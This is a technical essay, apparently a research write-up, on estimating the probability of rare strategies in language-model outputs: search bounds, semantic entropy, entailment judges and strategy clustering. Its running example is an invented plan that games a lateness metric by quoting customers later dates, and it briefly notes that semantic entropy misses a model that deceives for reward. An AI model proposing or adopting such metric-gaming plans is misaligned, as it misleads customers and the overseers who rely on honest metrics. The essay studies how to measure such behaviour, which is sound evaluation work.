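For the simplest kind of search, known as best-of-n, there is a firm link between how often search finds a strategy and how probable the strategy is in one fresh attempt. The search draws $n$ independent samples from the reference distribution and returns the one with the best score. Let $p$ be the class probability of strategy $c$. One sample misses the strategy with probability $1-p$, and all $n$ miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Search can't return a strategy that is in none of the samples, so

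$$P(\text{search returns } c) \;\leq\; 1-(1-p)^n \;\leq\; np$$

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of $n$ events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The limit applies to any scoring rule, however strongly it favours the strategy.

If the later-dates strategy has probability one in a million, a search over 1,000 samples returns it in at most 0.1% of runs. If the search instead returns it in half of all runs, its probability $p$ is at least $1 - 0.5^{1/1000}$, or about one in 1,400. So the probability of a strategy that best-of-n finds regularly can't be far below $1/n$.

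The word "regularly" is important because every run of a search can return a rare strategy, as long as the strategy differs between runs. For example, 10,000 odd strategies that each have a probability of one in a million have a combined probability of 1%, so 1,000 samples will contain about ten of them. If odd strategies tend to get the best scores, nearly every run will return one, but no particular one will be returned in more than 0.1% of runs. A single run that ends in the later-dates plan is therefore compatible with a very small $p$. Applying the limit in reverse requires repeating the whole search and counting how often the same strategy returns.

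*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves a related limit: the KL divergence between best-of-n and the model it samples from is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Other researchers had treated this formula as the exact divergence, but it can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as $n$ increases. The limit also applies to strategies, because the divergence over strategies can't exceed the divergence over texts. Always returning a strategy with probability one in a million would take a divergence of at least 13.8 nats, so a single round of selection would need at least about 2.7 million samples.

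### Why several rounds can find much rarer strategies

The limit on one-round selection fails once search builds on its own results. Suppose the invented later-dates plan needs three steps, each with probability 1/100 given the steps before it. Search draws 100 candidates for the first step, recognises a success, puts it in the next prompt and continues. Each round succeeds with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, so all three succeed with probability

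$$(1 - 0.99^{100})^3 \approx 0.25$$

A fresh attempt takes all three steps with probability one in a million. In 300 fresh attempts, the same number of draws as the search uses, the chance of at least one success is about 0.03%. Someone who saw the search succeed in a quarter of its runs, and wrongly applied the one-round limit to its 300 draws, would conclude that $p$ is at least about one in a thousand, which is nearly a thousand times too high.

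In this example, the last step has a probability of 1/100 given its context. The random loop succeeds only if it happens to pick a plan with the right step in all three rounds, so its probability of success is one in a million, the same as for a fresh attempt. Selection therefore accounts for the whole difference between one in a million and 25%. In a real search, revising could also make some steps more likely, and the random loop would then succeed more often than a fresh attempt.

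The example holds only if, at each intermediate step, the partial plan scores higher than its 99 competitors before the full strategy exists. Wider delivery windows might do so, because they already reduce the number of parcels that count as late. If the search picked out only one success in ten, it would find the strategy in about 0.09% of runs instead of 25%. The example also depends on there being only one route to the strategy, since any other route would raise the probability that a fresh attempt finds it.

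The probabilities of 1/100 must also be conditional on the earlier steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows how multiplying unconditional probabilities can give the wrong result. For example, two steps that depend on the same coin flip might each succeed half the time. If both need heads, they succeed together half the time, but if one needs heads and the other tails, they never do. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives one quarter in both cases.

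*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking each step can require exponentially fewer token draws than checking only complete outputs. In its example, a model writes zeros and ones at random, and the goal is a string of $D$ zeros. Checking only complete strings takes $2^D \times D$ token draws on average, while a perfect check after each token reduces this to $2D$. For 20 zeros, that is about 21 million draws against 40. Botta and colleagues say that real checks are imperfect and probably become less accurate on unfamiliar text, which is where a search for unusual plans would need them most.

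A weaker limit applies to search over several rounds. The chance of finding a strategy is at most the sum, over all draws, of its average probability given the prompt at that draw. With fresh attempts, every term is $p$ and the sum is $np$. In the three-step example, the search reaches the third round 40% of the time and then makes 100 draws at 1/100 each, so the limit is about 40%, while the actual rate is 25%. Using this limit requires measuring the strategy's probability under the prompts the search actually produced, not just its probability in a fresh attempt.

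### What the environment contributes

An agent that looks things up, runs programs or talks to customers also receives text that it did not choose. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, split the probability of a whole run accordingly. If $A_i$ is now the model's action at turn $i$ and $O_i$ is the observation that comes back, then, leaving out the starting situation,

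$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{i} P(A_i \mid \text{history})\; P(O_i \mid A_i, \text{environment})$$

Only the first factor describes the model. Suppose the courier's agent queries the delivery database with probability 0.5. One database in a hundred displays a note that lateness is counted from the quoted date, and an agent that reads such a note proposes later dates with probability 0.2. If the note is held fixed, the model's choices have probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Averaged over databases, this route has probability 0.001. The first probability measures how likely the model is to make these choices in this company's situation, and the second measures how often the strategy would turn up across companies.

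Holding observations fixed gets difficult after the first turn, because a recorded reply no longer fits if the resampled agent asks a different question. One can instead resample a single action from a recorded history, as Liang and colleagues do, or run the agent again from the start. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) reran whole conversations three times per task and had another model judge whether the outcomes matched. On three of their four sets of tasks, a second language model played the customer at temperature 0, which removes most of the customer's randomness. This isolates the agent's choices fairly well, but it doesn't average over the different things real customers might say.

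The agent's own model is a poor substitute for those customers. Oh and colleagues found that the probabilities it gave to the simulated customer's messages differed markedly from those given by the model that wrote them. Replayed actions can also mislead the model. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) explains that a model choosing actions from its own predictions can mistake its earlier actions for evidence about the task, and an action selected by search could have the same effect. If the transcript shows the agent opening the date-quoting system first, the model may infer that quoted dates are the problem and give a higher probability to proposing later dates than it would have at the start.

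## Group samples by mutual entailment

Semantic-entropy methods group samples that mean the same by testing for mutual entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two texts count as equivalent if each entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the procedure. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to longer answers and to models whose token probabilities aren't available.

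### From samples to entropy

The procedure starts by sampling $M$ answers to the same prompt, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1, with top-k at 50 and top-p at 0.9. They found that the exact settings mattered little for their purpose, but truncating the distribution this much could exclude a rare strategy altogether.

A judge, the model or person that decides whether two outputs belong to the same class, then tests whether each answer in a pair entails the other. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two answers, with the question as context, and asked whether the first entails the second.

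The grouping is greedy, meaning that it assigns each answer to a class in turn and never moves it. The first answer starts a class. The procedure compares each later answer with the first member of every existing class, adds it to a class if the two entail each other, and otherwise starts a new class. Comparing with one member is enough only if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, or 90 entailment tests counting both directions.

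The last step is to estimate the probability of each class and compute the entropy over classes:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

The result is zero if every answer means the same, and $\ln K$ if there are $K$ equally probable meanings.

### Six answers about late parcels

Suppose the courier company asks for one short suggestion and samples six answers. The answers and numbers are invented. The last column is each answer's probability raised to the power of one over its length in tokens, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

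| Answer | Tokens | Text probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hire more drivers. | 4 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2. Plan better routes. | 4 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 3. Take on extra drivers. | 5 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 4. Employ more drivers. | 4 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 5. Improve the routes. | 4 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| 6. Quote customers later dates. | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |

Answer 1 starts a class. Answer 2 doesn't match it, so it starts another. Answers 3 and 4 match answer 1. Answer 5 doesn't match answer 1 but matches answer 2. Answer 6 matches neither, so it starts a third class. This takes seven of the 15 possible comparisons and leaves three classes, with three, two and one members.

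### Three estimates of a class's probability

The simplest estimate is the share of samples in the class. If $m_c$ of the $M$ answers belong to class $c$, then

$$\hat P_{\text{share}}(c) = \frac{m_c}{M}$$

Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting entropy discrete semantic entropy, and used it for GPT-4, whose token probabilities they could not see. With token probabilities, one can instead add up the probabilities of the sampled texts in the class and divide by the total for the sample:

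$$\hat P_{\text{sum}}(c) = \frac{\sum_{s \in \text{sample},\, s \in c} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s \in \text{sample}} P(s \mid x)}$$

The main estimator of Farquhar and colleagues has this form but is length-normalised: it replaces each $P(s \mid x)$ with the geometric mean per token. For the six invented answers, the three methods give:

| Class | Share of samples | Summed probabilities | Length-normalised |
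|---|---|---|---|
| More drivers | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Better routes | 33% | 41% | 38% |
| Later dates | 17% | 0.09% | 7.5% |
| Entropy in nats | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The estimates for the common classes are close, but those for later dates differ by a factor of more than 180. Suppose the true class probability is 2%, mostly on wordings that the sample missed. The share of samples is about eight times too high, the summed estimate is 22 times too low, and the length-normalised estimate is nearly four times too high.

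Of the three, only the share of samples is right on average for a class chosen in advance, if the judge makes no mistakes. With six samples, the share can only be a multiple of one sixth, so any single estimate of a rare class will be far off, but more samples reduce the error.

The summed estimate divides by the total probability of the six texts, about 0.22, as if the sample contained everything the model might write. The other 78% of the probability belongs to texts missing from the sample. Meanings that didn't come up therefore get zero, and the classes that did come up share 100%, which is more than their true total. The share of samples has the same fault in any one sample, but not on average. The summed estimate for a single class can still be too low when most of its wordings are missing, as it is for later dates here. Without the division, the sum over a class's distinct texts is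 a valid lower bound on its probability, in this case 0.02%.

Repeated texts cause a further bias. Suppose one strategy has a single wording with probability 0.5 and another has 50 wordings with probability 0.01 each, so both have a class probability of 0.5. If the sum includes every sample, including repeats, each sample of the first strategy weighs 50 times as much as one of the second, and the estimate for the first strategy approaches 98% as the sample grows. Counting each distinct text once removes this bias, but the estimate is then accurate only after the sample has covered most of the wordings, which is infeasible for a 400-token plan.

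In long texts, the weights depend mostly on wording and length. The 253.8-nat plan for later dates gets about a millionth of the weight of an ordinary 240-nat plan. An ordinary plan that is 23 tokens longer also gets about a millionth of the weight, no matter how common its strategy is.

Length normalisation avoids such extreme weights, but the numbers it produces aren't probabilities of any event. The 0.56 for "Hire more drivers", for example, is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The three answers about drivers add up to 1.34 before division by the total. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that class "probabilities" could exceed one in this way, which is why they rescale, and that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. It also achieves very little for 400-token plans, because a rare choice barely changes the geometric mean (one divided by the perplexity).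 Every sample therefore gets nearly the same weight, and the estimate is close to the share of samples in the class.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared class frequencies with probability-weighted estimates for five models on four sets of questions. On average, the two distributions differed by 0.1% to 5.3% in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of classes. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both methods give 100% when all the answers fall into one class. The averages are also a poor guide to classes that appear only once, where the methods differ most in the courier example. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) compares both kinds of estimate with one that reserves some probability for unseen classes.

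### Entropy does not measure a named class

Entropy summarises the whole spread of meanings, whereas the courier question is about one of them. If a model proposes more drivers 90% of the time and later dates 10% of the time, its semantic entropy is 0.33 nats. The entropy would be the same if the two percentages were swapped.

A rare class also adds almost nothing to the entropy. A strategy with probability one in a million adds about 0.000014 nats, so two models can have nearly the same entropy even if only one of them ever uses the strategy.

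Low entropy does put some limit on rare classes. Merging all the other classes into one can't raise the entropy, so any class with probability $p$ satisfies

$$-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \leq \mathrm{SE}(x)$$

If the true entropy is 0.1 nats, every class has a probability either below about 2% or above about 98%. Using entropy to show that a strategy has a probability below one in a million would require an entropy below 0.000015 nats, which a handful of samples can't establish. Ten answers that all mean the same give an estimate of exactly zero, but if the later-dates strategy had a probability of 2%, ten samples would miss it about 82% of the time. McCabe and colleagues found that estimates from ten samples are usually lower than those from a hundred.

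Sampling can estimate the probability of a named class directly, because that probability is an expected value. If each sample scores 1 when it belongs to the class and 0 when it doesn't, the expected score is $P(c \mid x)$. Kuhn and colleagues write that the total probability of every way of giving the correct answer is intractable for free-form text, but that one can estimate the entropy because it is an expected value. Their first point is true of adding up the probabilities of all the wordings, but sampling doesn't require that sum. Rare strategies are difficult to estimate because they need many samples.

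The entropy formula in the first paper, by Kuhn and colleagues, as written, averages $-\ln P(c \mid x)$ over the distinct classes found, which gives every class equal weight. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. An average over samples would give the right value in expectation, because common classes come up more often. The later version weights each class by its estimated probability. A blog post of the same title by OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that this change gave much better results.

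### What the method was built to detect

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. If the meaning changes each time, the model probably can't answer the question reliably. They tested six models on five sets of questions in trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True), a method in which the model is shown several of its own answers and asked whether one of them is true.

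Later comparisons have been less favourable to semantic entropy. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that P(True) beat it on four of five datasets for Llama 2 70B Chat, one of the models in the earlier study. They grouped answers with DeBERTa rather than GPT-3.5, which may account for some of the difference.

The Oxford researchers say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong because of errors in its training data, when its reasoning fails systematically, or when it deceives in pursuit of a reward. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first failure with a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, so its semantic uncertainty was low.

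For the courier problem, what matters is how often the model proposes a plan, not whether the plan is correct. Good error detection is weak evidence that a method measures this frequency well. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so a method could get every class probability wrong and still score well if questions with wrong answers tended to show more spread. On a trivia test, Kuhn and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 by counting the distinct meanings among ten answers, which uses no class probabilities, and 0.83 with semantic entropy.

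### When the classes depend on order

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand for each of two datasets and found their judge about 93% accurate on one and 95% on the other. At a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsensical, its accuracy fell to 61% on a sample of 100. This is a reason to test a judge on unusual outputs as well as common ones, although a fluent but unusual plan isn't nonsense.

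Even a mostly accurate judge can produce unstable classes, because its verdicts need not be transitive. Suppose three answers are "quote dates a day later", "quote slightly later dates" and "quote dates two days later", and the judge finds "slightly later" equivalent to each of the other two but does not find those two equivalent to each other. If "slightly later" comes first, all three end up in one class. If it comes second or third, it joins whichever answer came first, and the remaining answer is left alone. The class that contains "a day later" can therefore have one, two or three members, depending only on the order.

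*A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) lists symmetry and transitivity among the conditions for a proper grouping, but real judges meet them only approximately. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classes may depend on the order of the samples, though they say this caused no noticeable problem with their short answers, where equivalence was usually clear.

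One remedy is to test every pair, as *VISTA* (2026) does. It links answers that entail each other and treats each connected set as a class. The order of the samples no longer matters, but chains of small differences can join answers that have little in common. In a large sample of courier plans, "quote accurate dates" might link to "quote cautious dates", and that to "quote later dates", which would put honest estimates in the same class as deliberately inflated ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which groups factual claims, adds a claim to a cluster if it matches any one member, and then needs a second algorithm to break up the larger clusters. A simple check for either problem is to shuffle the samples, group them again with the greedy method, and see how much the estimate changes.

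### Level of detail and length

Mutual entailment is a strict test, because a more detailed answer usually entails a less detailed one, but not the reverse. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 in two answers and to 1998 in a third. The procedure put the third answer in a separate class and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. The judge can also be too lenient. OATML describes a case in which the judge treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

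The wording of the judge's instructions affects how strict the test is. The instructions in *VISTA* are to ignore differences in level of detail and compare only the core claims. A judge following them would probably group "1998" with "1 October 1998", and would probably also group a plan that adds one day to quoted dates with a plan that adds two weeks.

Strict entailment is nearly useless for grouping whole plans by strategy. Two 400-token plans for hiring drivers will differ in numbers, timing and budget, so neither entails the other. A hundred such plans would each get their own class and an estimated probability of 1%, even though they all use the same strategy.

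Farquhar and colleagues split long texts into factual claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, extracted 150 claims and labelled 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. They had first considered regenerating each sentence, but the new sentence was often about something else, such as the person's family instead of their profession.

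This works for checking facts but would be misleading for the courier plan. A question written to fit the claim "quote customers later dates" might be "How should the company change the dates it quotes?" Most answers would then propose later dates, because the question already contains most of the strategy. The method estimates how stable a claim is once the topic is fixed, not how probable it is in a fresh attempt at the task.

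For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues also loosened the test, counting two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and they didn't contradict each other. The looser test allows answers to differ in detail, but it isn't transitive even with a perfect judge. For example, "quote dates two days later" and "quote dates five days later" both entail "quote later dates", so both match it, but they contradict each other.

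### Answers that differ in one decisive fact

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that comparing answers is the weakest part of these methods, and that researchers have spent most of their effort on the steps that follow. They tested common ways of comparing answers on sets of 1,000 pairs. For pairs of correct answers of very different length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital, entailment models gave a mean similarity of only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same. Embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that related texts lie close together, had the opposite problem. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the two versions still had a mean similarity of 0.91.

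A plan can likewise depend on one decisive fact. Two courier plans might share every paragraph about customer surveys and weekly reviews, but one adds two drivers to each route and the other adds two days to each quoted date. Their embeddings could easily be close together. An entailment model could make the opposite error and separate two plans that both quote later dates because one of them mentions a budget.

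Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to replace the usual comparison, using answers sampled from Llama 3.1 8B. Another model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. Training pulled pairs of right answers to the same question together and pushed right and wrong answers apart, which forces the encoder to focus on the fact at issue. The replacement improved the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. The best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy rose from 0.61 to 0.73 with the new encoder. Leaving out the question lowered one variant's score from 0.759 to 0.742, and it fell for all 18 combinations of model and dataset.

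This is strong evidence that better comparisons improve error detection, but weaker evidence that the classes are accurate, because the main results don't compare them with human groupings. The training also assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same. That is reasonable when the question is what the capital of France is, but false when it is how to reduce late deliveries, where hiring more drivers and planning better routes may both be good answers. An encoder for plans would need training pairs that share or differ in strategy, regardless of whether the plans are good.

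### How well the classes match a person's

McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings with a human one. They collected 131 questions with several correct short answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, and had GPT-4o-mini answer each 100 times. One person sorted the answers by meaning. The table gives the results for questions whose answers that person sorted into more than one class.

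| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows index | Normalised mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Mutual entailment, small inference model | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
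| Embeddings, hierarchical clustering | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs for which the method and the person agree on whether the answers belong together. The Fowlkes–Mallows index uses only pairs that the method, the person or both grouped together, and normalised mutual information measures how much knowing one grouping helps predict the other. All three equal 1 for identical groupings.

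Entailment is slightly better than embeddings on two of the three measures. Its main advantage is that it doesn't require choosing a radius, which can change the mutual information from 0.71 to 0.27. Where the person put all 100 answers in one class, GPT-4o-mini as judge kept 80% of the pairs together, and the small inference model kept 89%. So automatic judges separate a fair number of pairs that a person would group together, even when the answers are only a few words long.

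These scores are also insensitive to rare classes. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, and each answer is in only 99 of them, so a method that always put a unique answer in the wrong class would lose at most 2 percentage points of pairwise agreement. Testing whether a judge can recognise the later-dates strategy requires both plans that use it and plans that come close to it.

### Similarity without boundaries

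Many pairs of answers are neither the same nor entirely different, so one might prefer not to sort them into classes at all. Nikitin and colleagues point out that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being as distinct as "apple" and "house". Their alternative, kernel language entropy, uses graded similarities.

The method begins with the same samples and entailment tests. In each direction, a pair scores 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the two scores add up to a weight between 0 and 2. The weights form a matrix $W$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$, and the version that worked best overall computes the heat kernel

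$$K = e^{-tL}$$

where $t$ controls how far similarity spreads from one answer to the next. After rescaling $K$ so that its diagonal adds up to one, the method takes the von Neumann entropy, which is the ordinary entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For two answers with weight $w$ between them, the eigenvalues are $1/(1+e^{-2tw})$ and one minus that. At $t = 0.3$, the entropy is 0.69 nats if the answers contradict each other, 0.65 if they are neutral, and 0.54 if they entail each other. Partly similar answers therefore lower the entropy less than equivalent ones do, but with this kernel even equivalent answers don't bring it to zero.

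Nikitin and colleagues proved that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly. If the matrix has one block for each class and no similarity between blocks, its nonzero eigenvalues are the class probabilities. Across 12 models and five datasets, the graded version detected errors better overall than semantic entropy did. For Llama 2 70B Chat, it raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia questions and from 0.62 to 0.76 on arithmetic problems.

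But without boundaries between classes, the calculation contains no probability for any single strategy. The eigenvalues still add up to one but no longer correspond to individual meanings. In the example with two answers, the larger eigenvalue corresponds to an equal blend of both answers and the smaller one to the difference between them. Neither the blend nor the difference is an answer the model could generate.

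Averaging each sample's similarity to the later-dates plan would not measure how probable its strategy is. If one plan in a hundred is identical to it and the rest have nothing in common with it, the average similarity is 0.01. The average is also 0.01 if no plan uses the strategy but every plan resembles it very slightly, for instance because they all mention customers. Turning similarity into a probability requires a cutoff above which a plan counts as using the strategy, and that cutoff is a class boundary. Graded scores are still useful because one can report the estimate at several cutoffs and see whether it changes much.

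To estimate the probability of one named strategy, the judge can compare each plan with a written description of that strategy instead of sorting all the samples into groups. The estimate is the share of plans that fit the description. For 10,000 plans, this takes 10,000 judgments instead of up to about 50 million pairwise comparisons, and neither the order of the samples nor chains of similar plans can affect the result. The estimate does depend on how precisely the description distinguishes the strategy from similar ones, such as quoting honest but cautious dates.

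## Decide when two plans use the same strategy

A judge that compares each plan with a written description needs a way to decide which differences matter. Several research groups have tried fixed procedures for this. Most worked on mathematics problems, where one can check that two solutions are both correct and then ask only whether they work the same way.

### Why entailment breaks down for plans

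Mutual entailment puts almost every plan in its own class because plans specify so many details. Suppose two hiring plans each specify 20 details, such as the number of drivers and the starting month, and agree on each one independently with probability 80%. They agree on all 20 with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%.

Comparing embeddings instead can cause the opposite error, treating two answers as the same when they differ only in the key fact, as Hoche and colleagues showed. Telling the judge to compare only core claims, as *VISTA* does, helps only if the judge can tell which of a plan's many claims is the core one.

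Another option is to apply entailment to single steps, which are short enough for it. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* for practical problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. At each point in a solution, they sampled ten possible next steps and grouped them by mutual entailment. To choose a model to judge entailment, they had three people label 55 pairs of steps. The best of six models matched the majority label on 78.1% of the pairs, and GPT-4o matched it on 72.7%. Three of the six did no better than answering "no entailment" every time, which would have been right for 29 pairs (52.7%).

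The people disagreed too. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.61, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so a score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Even a judge that assesses every step correctly could fail to identify a plan's strategy, because plans with different strategies can share a step. For example, "Email the customers" could be a step in a plan that apologises for delays or in one that moves the quoted dates.

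### A definition of a different approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, define sameness by how a solution works. Two correct solutions to the same problem follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solution sets up the problem, for instance with an auxiliary function or by direct substitution
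- the representational viewpoint, such as placing a figure on coordinates or reasoning about the figure itself

Differences in wording, notation and layout don't count. For the courier, the tools could be what the company changes, such as its fleet, routes or promises. The set-up could be the assumed cause of lateness. The viewpoint could be whether lateness is about when parcels arrive or how the company records them. The later-dates plan differs from a hiring plan in all three.

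To test the definition, Lee and colleagues collected 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems and had two of their 17 annotators label each pair. The two annotators agreed on 80% of pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16 themselves. The researchers had selected equal numbers of same-approach and different-approach pairs, so guessing would produce about 50% agreement, which puts kappa at roughly 0.6. Agreement was 91% in algebra but 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Business plans have no standard list of techniques, so people may agree even less on whether two plans use the same strategy.

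The judge, GPT-5.2, matched the final labels on 85% of pairs. It was right on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, so it matched the researchers' decision on only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 also matched 85% overall, but it was right on 57 of the clear pairs and so on about 11 of the disputed ones. Two judges with the same overall score can therefore make quite different errors, and errors on clear pairs are more worrying.

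In early trials the judge split solutions too readily, treating a change of notation or an extra check as a new approach. The final instructions list differences to ignore and tell the judge to merge groups when in doubt. They also include a useful test: two solutions usually belong together if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both. This test separates a hiring plan, which works because more parcels arrive by the promised date, from the later-dates plan, which works because the company promises less. But a judge that merges when in doubt could still file an unusual plan under "better communication with customers", and when the true probability is tiny, a few such errors can change the estimate by more than the probability itself.

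There is some evidence that these approaches differ in more than name. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make 16 attempts at each problem, following approaches that GPT-5.2 had proposed. At least one attempt was correct on 83.9% of problems when all 16 followed one approach, and on 89.2% when they covered four.

### Shared setup and paraphrase

Word overlap and embedding distance take less compute than a judge, but Lee and colleagues found that these measures rated some pairs as similar when people had labeled them different, and other pairs as different when people had labeled them the same.

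Some of the disagreement came from setup that most solutions share, such as restating the problem and formatting the answer. For the median problem, a word picked at random from a correct solution appeared in about 61% of the correct solutions. Both measures were much worse at telling approaches apart on problems where this overlap was above the median. Hoche and colleagues found a similar effect in language models' internal representations, where "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" had a similarity of 0.87.

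Paraphrase causes the opposite error. When Lee and colleagues made small changes to wording or notation, such as moving the terms of an equation to one side, pairs with the same approach ended up farther apart than pairs with different approaches.

They also tested whether various measures could tell which of two sets of four solutions covered more approaches. The measures did well when one set used one approach and the other used two, but much worse when the counts were two and three or three and four. Noticing one unusual plan in an already varied sample is more like the harder comparisons.

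### Extracting the key concept

Summarising each solution before comparing it is one way to remove shared setup. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini name the most important concept in each solution, with a sentence of evidence. They asked for the narrowest concept that still covers the attempt, so "Pythagorean Theorem" is acceptable and "Geometry" is too broad. The model then received all the concepts for a problem and grouped those that described the same mechanism.

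The evidence that these groups are meaningful is indirect. Wu and colleagues took sets of four attempts and correlated the number of distinct groups with the chance that at least one attempt was correct. The rank correlation was 0.59 for groups of outlines and 0.32 for groups of full solutions. Each correlation was computed from only 16 averaged points, so 0.32 could easily be due to chance. Even a strong correlation would show only that the groups help predict success, and a person might still group the attempts differently.

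Extracting a single concept per text also works poorly for plans that combine strategies. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a model follows an outline based on a polynomial's discriminant, gets stuck, and finishes with calculus. An invented courier plan might combine hiring two drivers with adding ten days to every quoted date. If the extractor names the hiring, the sample counts as an ordinary plan. It would be better to ask which part of the plan produces the improvement. If the predicted number of late parcels stays low without the two drivers, the improvement comes from the later dates.

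### Embedding clusters with a tested threshold

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, got better results from embeddings by fitting them to human judgements. They define a strategy as a shared mathematical plan, invariant, decomposition or substitution, regardless of wording. Their procedure deletes the final answers, embeds each remaining text, and merges the closest groups until the average distance between groups exceeds a threshold.

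Two university mathematicians labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82. The researchers chose the threshold that best fitted a development set of human labels, then tested it on separate pairs. Of the pairs the procedure grouped together, 88% had been labelled as the same strategy (precision 0.88). The procedure grouped together 84% of all the pairs labelled as the same (recall 0.84).

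These results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who tested how well distances ranked solutions without first fitting a threshold to human labels. Precision and recall also depend on the mix of pairs. If 60% of pairs (an invented figure) shared a strategy, a procedure that put everything in one cluster would have a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1. A precision of 0.88 is much better, but it is weak evidence of whether the procedure would separate one odd plan from its nearest neighbours, because most pairs involve common strategies.

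Fu and colleagues used the clusters to compare two training methods on 441 problems, taking eight correct solutions from each method per problem. Their own method produced 2.68 strategies on average and the standard one 2.31, a difference of 0.37. The difference was 0.31 with another embedding model and 0.34 with solutions matched for length, so the comparison between methods is fairly robust even if individual clusters are not.

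### Fewer approaches after reinforcement learning

A validated judge can show whether training changes strategies or only wording. Lee and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each of 150 problems known to have at least three approaches, and had GPT-5.2 group the correct ones. They then calculated how many approaches one would expect to find among 16 correct solutions. If there are $M$ correct solutions and group $i$ contains $n_i$ of them, the expected number is

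$$\sum_i \left[1 - \binom{M-n_i}{16}\bigg/\binom{M}{16}\right]$$

Each term is the chance that a random 16 of the 64 solutions includes at least one member of that group. If the groups have 60, 3 and 1 members, the terms are 1, 0.59 and 0.25, so the expected number of approaches is about 1.8, even though the 64 solutions contain three. A strategy with a probability of one in a million would add almost nothing to the expected number.

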